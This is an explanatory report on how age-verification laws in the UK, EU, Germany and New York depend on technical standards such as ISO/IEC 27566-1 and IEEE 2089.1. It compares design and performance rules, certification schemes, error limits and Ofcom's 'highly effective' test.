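# Technical standards in law and the market for age verification and other safety technologies

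## How a law can depend on a technical standard

Age assurance is any way of establishing a user's age or age range. *Explaining age assurance* (Rijo, 2026) describes how services in the UK, the EU, Australia and a number of US states are now legally required to check age before letting people see or do certain things online. A technical standard is a published document, usually from a standards body, that sets agreed definitions, requirements or test methods. Laws can depend on these standards because legislators impose a duty to check age but seldom specify what a competent check involves, so someone else has to supply the technical details.

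A pornography site that has to keep out under-18s could ask visitors to tick a box, demand a passport scan, run each visitor's face through an age-guessing model, or check that the visitor holds a credit card. These options differ in cost, in how many teenagers get through, and in how much they reveal about the adults. If the law requires only that the site "check age", the operator will probably pick the cheapest option that a court might accept, and nobody knows in advance which one that is. Somebody has to decide which checks are good enough, whether that is the legislature, a regulator, a standards committee, a certifier, the vendor who sells the check, or eventually a judge. Linking the law to a technical standard is a way of choosing which of them decides.

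### The methods and their errors

Age verification calculates a person's age from the date of birth in an authoritative record, such as an identity document or a digital ID. Under ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the international standard on age assurance, a verification system must also make sure that the document is genuine, current and unrevoked, and that it belongs to the person presenting it.

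Age estimation infers a likely age from physical features, usually by applying a machine-learning model to a face image. It needs no document or name. Age inference deduces age from other facts. For example, someone who can authorise a credit card payment is presumably old enough for a bank to have issued the card, and an email address that has been in use for fifteen years also suggests an adult user. In self-declaration, the user types a birthday or ticks a box. Under the ISO/IEC standard, a system that relies on self-declaration alone counts as ineffective for deciding who gets access.

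Sources draw the lines between these methods differently. ISO/IEC's drafters class the analysis of a person's social media data or email usage as estimation, while *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) classes the age of an account as inference. Its review of 85 publications found researchers using "age verification" for document checks, algorithmic estimates, self-reported birthdays and even a bare access rule. This inconsistency is a bigger problem in a statute than in a literature review, because the choice of word can determine whether a face scan is lawful.

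Every age-check method sometimes passes a minor as old enough (false acceptance) and sometimes refuses an adult (false rejection). ISO/IEC calls these false positives and false negatives. The false acceptance rate is the share of minors tested who are passed, and the false rejection rate is the share of adults tested who are refused. According to Rijo, regulators accept false acceptance rates of 3 to 10%.

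Age estimation involves a trade-off between letting minors through and stopping adults. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that face-reading software had a mean error of 3.08 years in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If, as a rough model, the estimates follow a bell curve around the true age, that error implies a standard deviation of about 3.9 years, and about 40% of 17-year-olds would be estimated as 18 or over. Services therefore often set a higher threshold, for instance 25, and send anyone who looks younger to another check. In the same model, this cuts the share of 17-year-olds who pass the face scan to about 2%, but roughly nine in ten 20-year-olds then need another check. Real errors don't follow a bell curve exactly, and they differ between products and between groups of people. But any estimation system has this trade-off,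 and a legal rule on age checks is partly a decision about how to balance the two errors.

### Who writes standards, and who checks products against them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI), which send experts to the committees that write standards. Each text goes from working draft to committee draft to Draft International Standard, which is put to a ballot. The public can comment through national bodies, as it could when the age assurance text entered what Biometric Update's *New age assurance standard the culmination of 'enormous amount of work'* calls "the public enquiry phase". IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has its own working groups and approval board. Standards from all three organisations are voluntary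 until a law or contract makes them binding.

The people on the committees often have a commercial stake in the subject. Tony Allen runs the Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), a British company that certifies products against the ISO/IEC standard, and Biometric Update's *First international standard on age assurance sees publication* describes him as a major driver of its text. Iain Corby, who chaired the working group for IEEE's standard, heads the Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), the vendors' trade body. This is normal, since few people outside an industry know enough to write its standards. But a law that makes such a standard binding also gives legal weight to the choices of a fairly small group.

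Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product meets a standard. Accreditation is official recognition that the certifying body is competent to certify. In the UK, as AVPA explains, the UK Accreditation Service accredits the bodies that audit companies carrying out age checks.

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Certification Scheme for Age Assurance Systems and Components* (2025) sets out the steps for certification. The applicant writes a practice statement describing its methods, error rates and handling of data. Auditors review the paperwork and approve a test plan. After the tests, auditors compare the reported results with the raw data and logs, and watch the system run. Reviewers who took no part in the audit or testing then examine the file, and a certification officer decides whether to grant the certificate. A certificate lasts at most three years,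 with a surveillance audit every year. It covers a defined system or component, measured against the scheme's technical requirements, and does not certify the company's overall legal compliance. Whether it also satisfies a legal duty depends on whether and how the law refers to the standard.

### Ways of linking a law to a standard

A law can depend on a technical standard in at least six ways, which differ mostly in who can change the requirement later and how much freedom companies have to depart from the standard.

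A law is tied most tightly to a technical standard when it names one dated edition. In 2024 the US Department of Justice required state and local governments to make their websites and apps meet version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which the World Wide Web Consortium had published in June 2018. Version 2.2 had already come out in October 2023. When a US federal agency incorporates an outside document into a regulation, it adopts only the edition it approved, so later revisions have no legal effect until the agency acts again. Everyone can see exactly which text binds them, and officials have the chance to read it before they adopt it, but the text becomes outdated over time.

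Alternatively, a law can refer to whatever edition of a standard is current. Nevada requires businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the current version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which comes from a council that the big card networks founded. When the council revises the standard, the legal duty in Nevada changes without a vote in the legislature. Courts in several US states have objected that this technique hands lawmaking to a private body.

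Standards writers make the same distinction when they cite other documents. In the ACCS scheme, a dated reference means that edition only, and an undated one means the latest edition with its amendments. The scheme cites the age assurance standard, ISO/IEC 27566-1:2025, with its date, but cites whole series on software quality and software testing without one. A law that fixed the edition of a scheme like this would therefore still bring in some documents that can change.

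EU product safety law usually presumes that a product meets legal requirements if it follows certain technical standards. The Toy Safety Directive of 2009, for example, sets general safety requirements, and European standards bodies write detailed standards to match. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a toy that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The standard remains voluntary, but a manufacturer who departs from it has to submit the toy to an approved body for examination, which takes time and money. The EU's Digital Services Act has no equivalent for age checks. It commits the European Commission to supporting voluntary standards on protecting minors online, but following one doesn't create a presumption of compliance.

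A regulator can also link a law to a standard through guidance or a code. According to AVPA's *Standards and certification*, the UK Home Office recommended BSI's PAS 1296:2018 to online sellers of age-restricted goods. A seller who ignored the advice broke no law, but would have had to justify that choice if a child had bought a knife. Codes can carry more weight. Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, a service that takes the measures in a code from Ofcom, the communications regulator, counts as having met the corresponding duty. Ofcom's *Part 3 guidance on highly effective age assurance* helps services judge whether their checks are good enough for those measures.

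Germany comes closest to having a list of approved products. Its Commission for the Protection of Minors in the Media (KJM) assesses age-verification concepts submitted by companies and publishes those that pass. A site can be fairly confident of its legal position if it uses a listed system, but carries the risk itself if it uses another. In *Trustworthy Age Assurance?*, a study for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, Sas and Mühlberg (2024) count the KJM's work among existing certification frameworks, alongside those of BSI, IEEE and ISO/IEC. They recommend building frameworks at European level so that member states do not diverge.

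The loosest way for a law to refer to technical standards is through an open-ended phrase. Texas's House Bill 1181, which the US Supreme Court upheld in June 2025, covers sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. It accepts digital identification, or a commercial system that uses either government-issued ID or a "commercially reasonable method" drawing on public or private transactional data, such as mortgage, education or employment records. The statute sets no error rate, names no standard and creates no certifier. In practice, vendors propose methods as reasonable, sites buy them, and the state's attorney general or a court may later disagree. On a plain reading, the law excludes face scans, the method that needs the least paperwork, because they are neither government ID nor transactional data.

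### Performance standards and design standards

The Texas example mixes two styles of rule. A performance standard requires a result, such as a maximum error rate, and leaves the method open. A design standard requires a stated method, component or architecture. The same duty on the pornography site in our example could be written in either form.

Written as a performance standard:

> The service must use an age check that, in an independent test, wrongly passes no more than 1 in 100 users aged 16 or 17 and wrongly refuses no more than 5 in 100 adults.

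Written as a design standard:

> The service must obtain an image of the user's passport, driving licence or national identity card and match its photograph to a live image of the user's face.

An inspector can enforce the design version in an afternoon by opening the site and checking whether it demands a document. But an adult with no passport or licence cannot get in. If teenagers find a reliable way to defeat the face match, the site still complies while admitting them. Every company whose product does not scan documents is shut out of the market.

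The performance version avoids these problems, but somebody has to measure the result. The illustrative rule specifies users aged 16 or 17 because the result depends on who is tested. With the bar at 18, the rough model of face estimation from earlier passes about 40% of 17-year-olds. The same software passes only about 13% of an even spread of children from 8 to 17, because hardly any ten-year-old looks 18. If a law allowed no more than 15% false acceptance but didn't specify the test subjects, a vendor could pass by including younger children. A performance standard in law therefore usually needs a second standard for the test. International test standards for age checks are still unfinished.

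### What the age-assurance standards contain

BSI published the earliest of the three main documents, PAS 1296:2018, as a code of practice containing recommendations. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is quicker to produce and less formal than a full British Standard. BSI aimed the code at businesses that sell age-restricted goods, stream adult content, or run dating or gambling services. Professional Security, a trade magazine, reported when the code was launched that its main idea was that a service should be able to confirm a customer's age without getting access to the customer's full identity.

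PAS 1296 shows the problem with naming a specific edition of a standard. ACCS describes it as withdrawn and has moved its scheme to the ISO/IEC text, which Biometric Update also reports as the replacement, but BSI's shop still listed the document, *Online age checking*, at £126 in August 2026. Any contract or official guidance that names PAS 1296:2018 will keep referring to the old document until someone edits it.

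IEEE 2089.1-2024, the Standard for Online Age Verification, came next. IEEE's board approved it in March 2024, and IEEE (2024) published it that May. Despite its title, it covers age estimation as well as verification. AVPA's *IEEE 2089.1* describes a process of working out which laws apply, choosing a method, carrying out the check and measuring the level of assurance achieved, with privacy and security protections throughout. The measurement step is its distinctive feature. 5Rights Foundation is the children's charity whose principles shaped the IEEE series. Its *IEEE Standard for Online Age Verification* lists four levels of confidence: asserted, standard, enhanced and strict. "Asserted", the lowest, is for an age that the user merely states.

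An assurance level combines several measurements. IEEE lists six indicators of confidence, each with its own scale: accuracy, frequency of assurance, counter-fraud measures, authenticity, frequency of authenticity, and birth date. A system could therefore score well on accuracy and badly on fraud. A statute could require "enhanced" assurance for gambling and "standard" for a chat forum, much as electrical codes refer to ratings. However, Chen (2026), in *What is IEEE 2089?*, a guide from the identity vendor Persona, counts five levels, with "basic" added between "asserted" and "standard". A statute that used these labels without specifying the edition and definitions would risk litigation.

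ISO/IEC 27566-1:2025, published in December 2025, is the newest age assurance standard and the most likely to appear in future laws. The 29-page document describes age assurance systems under five characteristics.

The most important functional requirement is binding, meaning that the result must belong to the person in front of the screen and nobody else may use it. The performance clauses cover accuracy, errors, speed and how evenly errors fall across gender, ethnic and other groups. The privacy clauses require a system to collect the minimum data and use it only for the age check unless the user explicitly consents to more. They also bar biometric images and copies of identity documents from audit logs. The security clauses deal with photographs held up to the camera, false beards, fake documents and replayed results, and they require the system to deny access by default when it breaks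 down. The acceptability clauses cover language, disability, complaints and alternatives for people who lack standard documents.

The standard is a framework, so an engineer could not build an age check from it, and two conforming systems might have nothing technical in common. It leaves the choice of permitted methods to "policy makers", who may stay neutral or mandate a technology. BSI's *Global framework for trustworthy age assurance to protect children online* (2026) presents the lack of a mandated technology or single approach as a strength.

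The ISO/IEC standard also contains no pass mark. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2023), a working draft from December of that year, lists asserted, basic, standard, enhanced and strict age assurance in its table of contents. The published text has none of these levels, and its drafters expressly declined to label or categorise the indicators of effectiveness. Allen, quoted in Biometric Update's *ACCS partners with IEEE on certification program for 2089.1 age assurance standard*, says the ISO/IEC and IEEE standards have similar principles, but IEEE's includes specific metrics to hit.

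In standards of this kind, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. ISO/IEC 27566-1 requires a company to determine its overall accuracy and state it in its practice statement, but only recommends that it measure and report its false acceptance and false rejection rates. Overall accuracy is the share of all results that are correct, and on its own it can mislead. A check that passes everyone is 90% accurate if 90% of the people tested are adults. So a law that required only conformity with ISO/IEC 27566-1 would impose real duties on privacy, binding, security and documentation, but would not limit how many children could pass the check.

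Certifiers have to fill that hole with numbers of their own. These are the levels in the ACCS scheme:

| Level | Minimum accuracy | Minimum test group | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 80% | 30 people | Low-risk uses only |
| Effective | 90% | 300 people in one demographic group | Moderate risk |
| Highly Effective | 95% | 300 people, both genders, at least three skin tone groups | High risk |
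| Strict | 99% | 3,000 people across multiple demographics and environments | Very high risk |

ACCS's testers must also analyse false positives and false negatives separately, which guards against a system scoring well by letting everyone through. The 95% figure comes from ACCS, a private company, and is not a UK legal threshold, even though ACCS and Ofcom both use the phrase "highly effective".

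Anyone can read ISO/IEC 27566-1 for free, although ISO normally charges for its standards. The European Commission, the International Telecommunication Union and AVPA asked for the exception, according to Biometric Update's *International age assurance standard to be open, free of charge* (2026). IEEE's standard costs non-members $77. Free access matters more once a law refers to a standard, because people ought to be able to read the rules that bind them.

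Part 2 will fill these gaps by describing technical approaches and giving guidance on choosing between them. It was still a draft in July 2026, with a round of comments about to close, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance standard builds out with new draft on analysis of age check systems*. BSI has listed a proposal from CEN, one of the European standards bodies, titled *Adoption of a New Work Item ISO/IEC 27566-2*. A European version would be a first step towards a presumption like the one toy makers have, but the EU would have to legislate to create that presumption.

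A law that sets a performance requirement needs Part 3, which covers how to analyse and compare systems, including which indicators to use, how to choose test methods and whom to test. The committee approved it as a Draft International Standard in July, with a 12-week ballot, and it was in public draft by mid-September (McConvey, 2026, *Part 3 of international age assurance systems*). By October, work had also begun to advance on a Part 4, on interoperability (McConvey, 2026, *Part 4 of global age assurance standard to cover interoperability*). A legislature drafting an age-check law in December 2026 can therefore cite a finished international vocabulary and a finished list of characteristics. But Part 3 is still a draft, so to test whether a system works, the legislature has to use IEEE's scales, rely on a certifier's scheme, or write its own method.

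## The case for binding minimum standards

A site that has to check ages chooses and pays for the check, but it bears little of the harm if the check is bad. The harm falls on the twelve-year-old who gets through, or on the adults whose passport scans the vendor leaks. Those adults didn't choose the vendor and had no way of inspecting it. People who want binding minimum standards conclude that a free market will mostly supply checks that suit sites, and that only a legislature, or a regulator with the power to fine, can set a minimum standard.

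### The Kidron Bill

Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who chairs the 5Rights Foundation, introduced the Age Assurance (Minimum Standards) Bill in May 2021. It would have required Ofcom to write a code setting minimum standards for every system that estimates or verifies a user's age. Sites would not have had to check ages, but any that did would have had to meet the standards.

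The Lords debated the Bill on 19 November 2021, and Parallel Parliament's *Age Assurance (Minimum Standards) Bill [HL]* (2021) reproduces the official record. As Kidron described it, an age check would have to work, collect only the information needed to establish age, and use it for nothing else. Companies would have to store and dispose of the data to measurable standards. The strength of the check would depend on the risk. Kidron thought it foolish to ask a child for a passport to visit the world of Peppa Pig, and a travesty that 80% of pornography sites didn't even have a tick box. Systems would have to allow for children lying about their age, and anyone misjudged, child or adult, would need a way to challenge the result.

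Kidron told the House, "These are not technical standards". The Bill named no method, and she listed several that might qualify, including speech analysis, parental controls and age tokens from trusted partners. Peers who supported the Bill were therefore voting for Ofcom to say what any method had to achieve, not for face scans or identity documents.

She wanted the standards to be compulsory because the government was already working on a voluntary one, and "a voluntary standard needs volunteers". She predicted that it would improve the good companies and leave the bad ones as they were. This is probably her best argument, since the companies most likely to adopt a voluntary standard are the ones that need it least. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, gave the House two recent examples of weak guidance, neither of which had sanctions attached. The month before, the Information Commissioner's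 Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had published its "expectations" on age checks, and Ofcom had published guidance for video-sharing sites that listed factors companies "may consider".

Baroness Harding, who had worked in food retailing, compared online age checks with alcohol sales. In her teens, a shop or pub that sold her a beer faced no consequences. Once the law penalised sellers, the trade built its own system. The Wetherspoon pub chain launched Think 21 in 2005, training staff to ask anyone who looked under 21 for identification, and this later became Think 25. Harding meant this as support for the Bill, but it fits just as well with a law that penalises the bad result without setting a standard for the check.

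The minister, Lord Parkinson, agreed with the Bill's aims but declined to support it. He said the coming Online Safety Bill was a better vehicle, because Ofcom could name specific standards in its codes, and companies would have to follow a code or show that they had achieved an equivalent outcome. Ofcom would also get powers against companies based abroad. He objected that several of Kidron's requirements repeated data protection law, so Ofcom would be regulating matters that the ICO already covered. Kidron had already argued that the two regulators would have to work together whichever Bill passed, because these businesses depend on data. It was also far from certain that the Online Safety Bill would produce standards at all, and Carnegie UK Trust's *What measures are there to protect children?* had found the draft unclear on that point.

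The Lords gave the Bill a second reading and sent it to committee, where it stopped. UK Parliament's *Age Assurance (Minimum Standards) Bill [HL]* (2021) lists nothing after a set of amendments from February 2022. The record, last updated on 28 April 2022, shows that Parliament neither passed nor defeated the Bill and that Kidron never withdrew it. The Bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended that day.

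Kidron had warned that the government's route could not produce a working code before 2024, and it took even longer. The Online Safety Act's rules for pornography publishers came fully into force on 17 January 2025, according to Bristows' *Age Assurance under Part 5 OSA* (2026), and the duties to protect children on other services followed that July. ISO and IEC published their age assurance standard in December 2025, four years after Parkinson cited its development as a reason for confidence. Parkinson was right that the larger Act would bring stronger enforcement, but it requires "highly effective" checks without setting an error rate.

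### What sites buy when there is no floor

In the 2021 debate, Lord Lipsey named the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, among the enemies of Kidron's Bill. By July 2025 the group was asking for stricter rules than Kidron had proposed. It still doubted that age checks would achieve their goals, but it wanted them to be safe because the Online Safety Act had made them unavoidable for millions of people.

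Open Rights Group's *Regulating Age Verification* (2025) describes how platforms choose a vendor when the law contains no privacy standard. Convenience usually favours a US vendor that is close to the platform and used to permissive data laws. Cost also matters, and a cheap vendor may spend less on security or make its money by collecting users' data. A platform that has to know which users are children for several legal purposes will also want one tool that serves them all, and such a tool probably collects more than a yes or no. None of these considerations rewards a vendor for collecting as little data as possible about the user.

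Data protection law already applies to age checks, but the group says the ICO rarely if ever enforces it, apart from cases of spam and cold calling, so a company that breaks the rules runs little financial risk. It also argues that the ICO would find it easier to police one agreed standard than dozens of small vendors, each with its own privacy arrangements.

It proposes amending the Online Safety Act so that every tool used under the Act must be certified against a single standard. The ICO or Ofcom would appoint the certification body and approve changes to the standard. The body would have to publish the standard free of charge, along with a register of approved providers and regular reports of security problems. Users could choose their own age-check tool, and sites would have to accept it. The requirements would include limits on logging, outside testing for vulnerabilities, rewards for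 people who report flaws, and zero-knowledge techniques where possible. (A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to let someone prove they are over 18 without revealing anything else, even their date of birth.) The regulator could fine companies that broke the standard and order them to delete data.

Open Rights Group's *Age Verification amendment*, a clause drafted during an earlier attempt to introduce age checks for pornography, would have required providers to get a regulator's approval before operating. The group opposes many age-check laws and Kidron, a peer, campaigned for them, but both wanted similar minimum standards. The group is mainly concerned with adults' data, while Kidron cared at least as much about whether children got past the checks.

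BSI also wants the government to build on an existing standard, but its proposal is softer because it describes standards as voluntary and didn't ask Parliament to make this one compulsory. In 2026 the UK government announced a ban on social media for under-16s without settling how platforms would check ages. BSI's *Government urged to look to global age assurance framework for social media* (2026), issued on 18 June, asked ministers and Ofcom to use ISO/IEC 27566-1 rather than start from scratch. BSI argues that the standard is ready, that it promotes sharing as little information as possible, and that companies could use the same approach in several countries. BSI has a commercial interest here, since it sells certification and consultancy as well as being the national standards body.

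If ministers went further than BSI asked and made conformity a legal duty, the Open Rights Group would get much of what it wants on privacy and security. But because the standard has no pass mark, the ban would still need a separate limit on how many 14-year-olds may get past the checks.

### Germany's published criteria

Germany has had a binding minimum standard since 2003, when a treaty between its states took effect. The treaty allows online pornography only if the operator ensures that minors can't access it. It doesn't describe how to check age, so the youth-media regulator, the KJM, has published criteria that divide the check into two steps.

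The first step is identification, in which the system has to establish at least once that a particular person is an adult. In the early years, somebody had to see the customer and the identity document in person, for example at a post office counter, or the system could rely on the check a bank made when the customer opened an account. The second step is authentication, in which the system has to establish, each time the customer comes back, that this is the same person. It also has to discourage customers from sharing their login, for instance by tying the login to a device or by letting anyone who has the login run up charges on the owner's account.

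The KJM uses these criteria to assess the concepts that companies submit. It also assesses single modules, so a site can combine one firm's identification step with another firm's authentication step. The treaty provides no formal licence for these systems, so assessment is voluntary and operators remain responsible for what happens on their sites. They must still keep children out. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice held that entering an identity card number was not an adequate check, because teenagers could easily obtain a parent's or an older friend's details.

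The German system shows that a regulator can set a minimum standard and assess products against it for two decades. But large pornography sites based abroad continued to operate without adequate checks, and the media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia spent years in litigation trying to make them comply. A minimum standard binds only the companies a regulator can reach, which was part of Parkinson's case for waiting.

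### New York's error limits

New York went further than Germany and set numerical standards. Its SAFE for Kids Act, signed in 2024, stops social media platforms from showing under-18s feeds personalised from their data, or sending them notifications about those feeds between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent consents. The Act left the details of the age checks to the state's Attorney General, who proposed rules in 2025. According to ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), the Attorney General released the final rules on 28 July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027.

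A platform may use estimation, inference or verification, but each method has to keep its false acceptances within these limits, which Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* reports:

| Age of the minor | Largest share a method may pass as adult |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% |
| 8 to 13 | 1% |
| 14 to 15 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

Each method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to get round it. An accredited third party must test and certify every method each year, and platforms must keep the results for at least ten years.

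Separate limits for each age group stop a vendor from improving its score by testing on younger children. They also make the rule stricter than the 15% figure suggests. Rescorla and Cooper (2025) point out in *New York Office of the Attorney General’s Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE)* that the best face-reading software in NIST's tests had a better than 25% chance of taking a 17-year-old for 18 or over. A platform therefore can't set the bar at 18. In the rough bell-curve model of face estimation used earlier, the limit for 17-year-olds would require a bar of about 21. The limit for 14- and 15-year-olds would raise it to between 22 and 23, and nearly nine in ten 18-year-olds would then fail the face scan. Good products do better than this model predicts. In Australia's official trial of age-assurance technology, software from the British company Yoti wrongly refused 53% of 18-year-olds,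 11% of 21-year-olds and nobody aged 22 or over.

The rules set no limit on these false rejections. The Attorney General's office reasoned that platforms want adult users and will work to let them in. Rescorla and Cooper, writing for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, doubt this because each additional method costs money and needs support staff. They asked for a cap on the share of adults who fail every method a platform offers, but the final rules didn't adopt one, according to the institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*. Testers must measure false rejections, users can appeal, and a platform that checks government ID must generally offer an alternative without ID. But the certification reports don't have to be public, so outsiders may never learn how many adults the checks wrongly reject.

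The treatment of inconclusive results is another weak spot. If every method a platform offers is inconclusive and the platform doesn't otherwise know that the user is a minor, it may presume that the user is an adult. The limits on false acceptances exclude inconclusive results, so a 15-year-old who gets in this way apparently wouldn't count toward them. The 2025 proposal had a second test aimed at this, which required at least one method on each platform to keep false acceptances and inconclusive results combined within the same percentages.

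Companies that sell age checks like the numerical limits. Andy Lulham of Verifymy, which infers age from email addresses, called those for 16- and 17-year-olds pragmatic. Platforms oppose the limits, and NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, complains in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that the vendors praising the rules will profit from them. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (Fingerlakes1.com, 2026) reports that the group sued on 23 November 2026 in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. NetChoice argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and burdening adults who want to keep personalised feeds. The case was still pending at the end of November, so a court could block the limits before any platform has had to meet them.

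### Does a binding minimum freeze today's methods?

The main objection to all these schemes is that regulators base minimum standards on today's products. Vendors then build to pass the test, sites buy whatever passes, and better ideas that don't fit the test find no customers. Parkinson raised a similar concern when peers asked why the Online Safety Bill didn't require age verification, saying that the most effective method today might not be the most effective later.

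Supporters of minimum standards reply that the standards should describe what a check must achieve, and that a body other than Parliament should be able to revise them. Clement-Jones cited the British Board of Film Classification, which was to regulate age checks for pornography under Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 until the government decided not to implement that part. The Board chose principles over a fixed list of approved solutions so that vendors would keep innovating. Kidron's Bill put the standards in an Ofcom code, and the Open Rights Group would let the certification body change them with a regulator's approval, so neither approach would need a new Act each time the technology changed. Harding added that companies can't start building until they know what the regulator will accept, so a clear minimum encourages new products.

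Germany offers some evidence for the reply. The KJM's criteria at first relied on a clerk checking the customer in person. The KJM later accepted identification by webcam, then software that matches a face to a document. In 2022 it approved systems that estimate age from a face without a document, provided the user appears to be at least 23. The minimum standard therefore didn't freeze the methods, but the change took nearly two decades, and for much of that time anyone with a method that needed neither a document nor a human check had little chance in Germany.

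The 15% error allowance for 17-year-olds is the part of New York's rules most likely to become outdated. It makes sense while face scans have trouble telling 17 from 18. If the software improves, the allowance will be too lax, and nothing will push vendors to do better until the Attorney General writes new rules. The current rules came out about two years after the Act.

The 98% requirement could also narrow the choice of methods, even though it doesn't prescribe any. Rescorla and Cooper point out that a detection rate means little without a fixed list of tricks to test. A method that catches every photograph held up to the camera but misses every other trick would score 98% on a test with 98 photographs and two other tricks, and 50% on a test with equal numbers of each. As teenagers turn to tricks that are harder to catch, such as using a virtual private network to appear to be in another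 state, a platform may have to collect precise location data or admit only certain approved devices to keep its score up. Rescorla and Cooper would replace the number with a duty to take appropriate steps against the most common tricks. Platforms would then have more freedom to choose their methods, but the certifier would have to decide which steps are appropriate.

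## The case for fixing the result and leaving the method open

New York lets platforms choose their own methods, but limits how often each method may fail. Ofcom, many US legislatures and the main trade body for age-check companies prefer looser rules that state what a check must achieve, usually without a numerical target, and let sites choose how.

The best argument for fixing the result is that the same method can work well or badly depending on how it is used. Suppose two dating sites both scan faces. The first checks that a live person is in front of the camera, and sends anyone who looks under 25 to a second check. The second accepts an uploaded photograph and admits anyone the software estimates to be 18 or older. Both sites would comply with a law that required face scans, but the second would fail a law that required an effective check.

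### The UK's "highly effective" test

The Online Safety Act requires companies that publish pornography, and sites that let users post it, to use age checks that are "highly effective" at telling whether a particular user is a child. Parliament left Ofcom to explain what "highly effective" means.

Section 82 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires Ofcom's guidance for publishers of pornography to include examples of age checks that are and are not highly effective, the principles Ofcom will use to judge compliance, and examples of likely breaches. The guidance "may refer" to technical standards "(where they exist)". The ISO/IEC standard on age assurance was still a draft when Parliament passed the Act in October 2023. Unlike EU law for toy makers, section 82 gives a site no presumption of compliance for following a standard.

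The Act is similarly cautious about interoperability, the ability of one company's system to use the result of another's check. Ofcom may discuss interoperability in its guidance for publishers, and must have regard to it when writing codes for sites with user posts. But neither provision makes a site accept a check that the user has already passed elsewhere, and Ofcom only asks sites to follow developments in interoperability and consider using them.

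Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025), which covers sites with user posts, sets four criteria:

- Technical accuracy is how well a method determines age in laboratory tests.
- Robustness is how well it does so in real use, with bad lighting, cheap cameras and teenagers trying to cheat.
- Reliability means that the same input gives the same answer, and that the evidence of age comes from a trustworthy source.
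- Fairness means that errors don't fall more heavily on some groups than others.

A check has to meet all four criteria. A face scan could be very accurate in a laboratory but not robust, because it accepts a character from a video game, as reportedly happened with the checks on Reddit and Discord in 2025.

Ofcom also lists methods it considers capable of passing the test. In October 2026 it made a similar assessment for the planned under-16 ban. Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks* names the four methods assessed.

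| Method | What it relies on | Listed for 18 | Listed for 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo ID matching | A document compared with a live image of the user | Yes | Yes |
| Facial age estimation | The features of the user's face | Yes | Yes |
| Open banking | The age on record at the user's bank | Yes | Yes |
| Digital identity services | A reusable credential, often kept in a phone wallet | Yes | Yes |
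| Mobile network check | Whether the network has lifted its filter on adult sites | Yes | No |
| Credit card check | The card issuer's duty to lend only to adults | Yes | No |
| Email-based check | Other services where the address has been used | Yes | No |

Ofcom's list of seven methods is not exhaustive, and using one of them doesn't guarantee compliance, because Ofcom judges the whole process rather than the method alone. A certificate may help a site show that it considered the four criteria, but it doesn't guarantee compliance either. Ofcom also names checks that cannot pass, including debit cards, which children can hold, and terms of service that ban under-18s.

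The test also includes some design requirements alongside results, however. A site that estimates age should set a higher threshold of the kind described earlier, which Ofcom calls a challenge age. Ofcom also expects face scans and ID matching to include liveness detection, which checks that a real person is present rather than a photograph. These requirements are probably sensible, and Ofcom will consider an alternative to a challenge age if a site can show that it works as well.

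SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on age checks to protect children online* reports that Ofcom decided in January 2025 not to set numerical thresholds for age checks, but thought they might complement its criteria once testing methods and standards had developed. PC Gamer's *UK regulators explain what highly effective age assurance for the Online Safety* criticises a later joint statement by Ofcom and the ICO for not explaining how anyone should assess the criteria.

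Even the term "false positive" is used inconsistently. Ofcom's glossary defines it as an adult whom the system takes for a child, while ISO/IEC and Ofcom's own 2026 report use it for a child who passes as an adult. A site that asks its vendor for the "false positive rate" could therefore receive the wrong number without either side noticing. A legal limit on these errors would have forced somebody to settle the definition.

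### What British sites did

Pornography sites with user posts had to have age checks in place by 25 July 2025. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), which the Act required, 41 of the 100 most popular pornography services in the UK had age checks in August 2025. By June 2026, 64 had them, including all of the top ten. Another ten blocked British visitors, and the other 26 showed pornography to anyone.

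The number rose from 41 to 64, but Ofcom also found that it had been dropping steadily since January 2026, so it must have been above 64 at the start of the year. The top 100 ranks sites by popularity. Sites that add checks lose visitors and sites without them gain some, so the sites without checks move up the ranking. The count therefore depends on where the audience goes as well as on how many sites comply.

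It is hard to say how much of the increase the open wording explains. The Age Verification Providers Association's *AV providers congratulate Ofcom on doing what no other regulator has achieved* (2025) gives two reasons why big sites such as Pornhub agreed to comply: users could choose the method they felt most comfortable with, and every site faced the same threat of fines or blocking. The association's members gain when more methods are lawful and more sites have to buy one. In Germany, sites could also combine approved modules, yet large foreign sites ignored the rules for years, so enforcement probably mattered more than flexibility. By July 2026 Ofcom had opened 23 investigations into the companies behind 88 adult services, and 73% of those services had added checks or blocked British users.

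Ofcom demanded detailed information from 32 services (19 pornography, nine social media and four dating). The sample isn't representative, but it shows what companies buy when they have a choice. The average service offered three methods. On the pornography services, face scans made up 68% of completed checks between July and November 2025. Email-based and mobile network checks made up 12% each, although only five services offered email checks and only two offered mobile network checks. One company offered no face scans, and 55% of its users chose the email check. Digital identity services, offered by 12 of the 19, accounted for only 2%. One company dropped them after a week because users found the process long and gave up.

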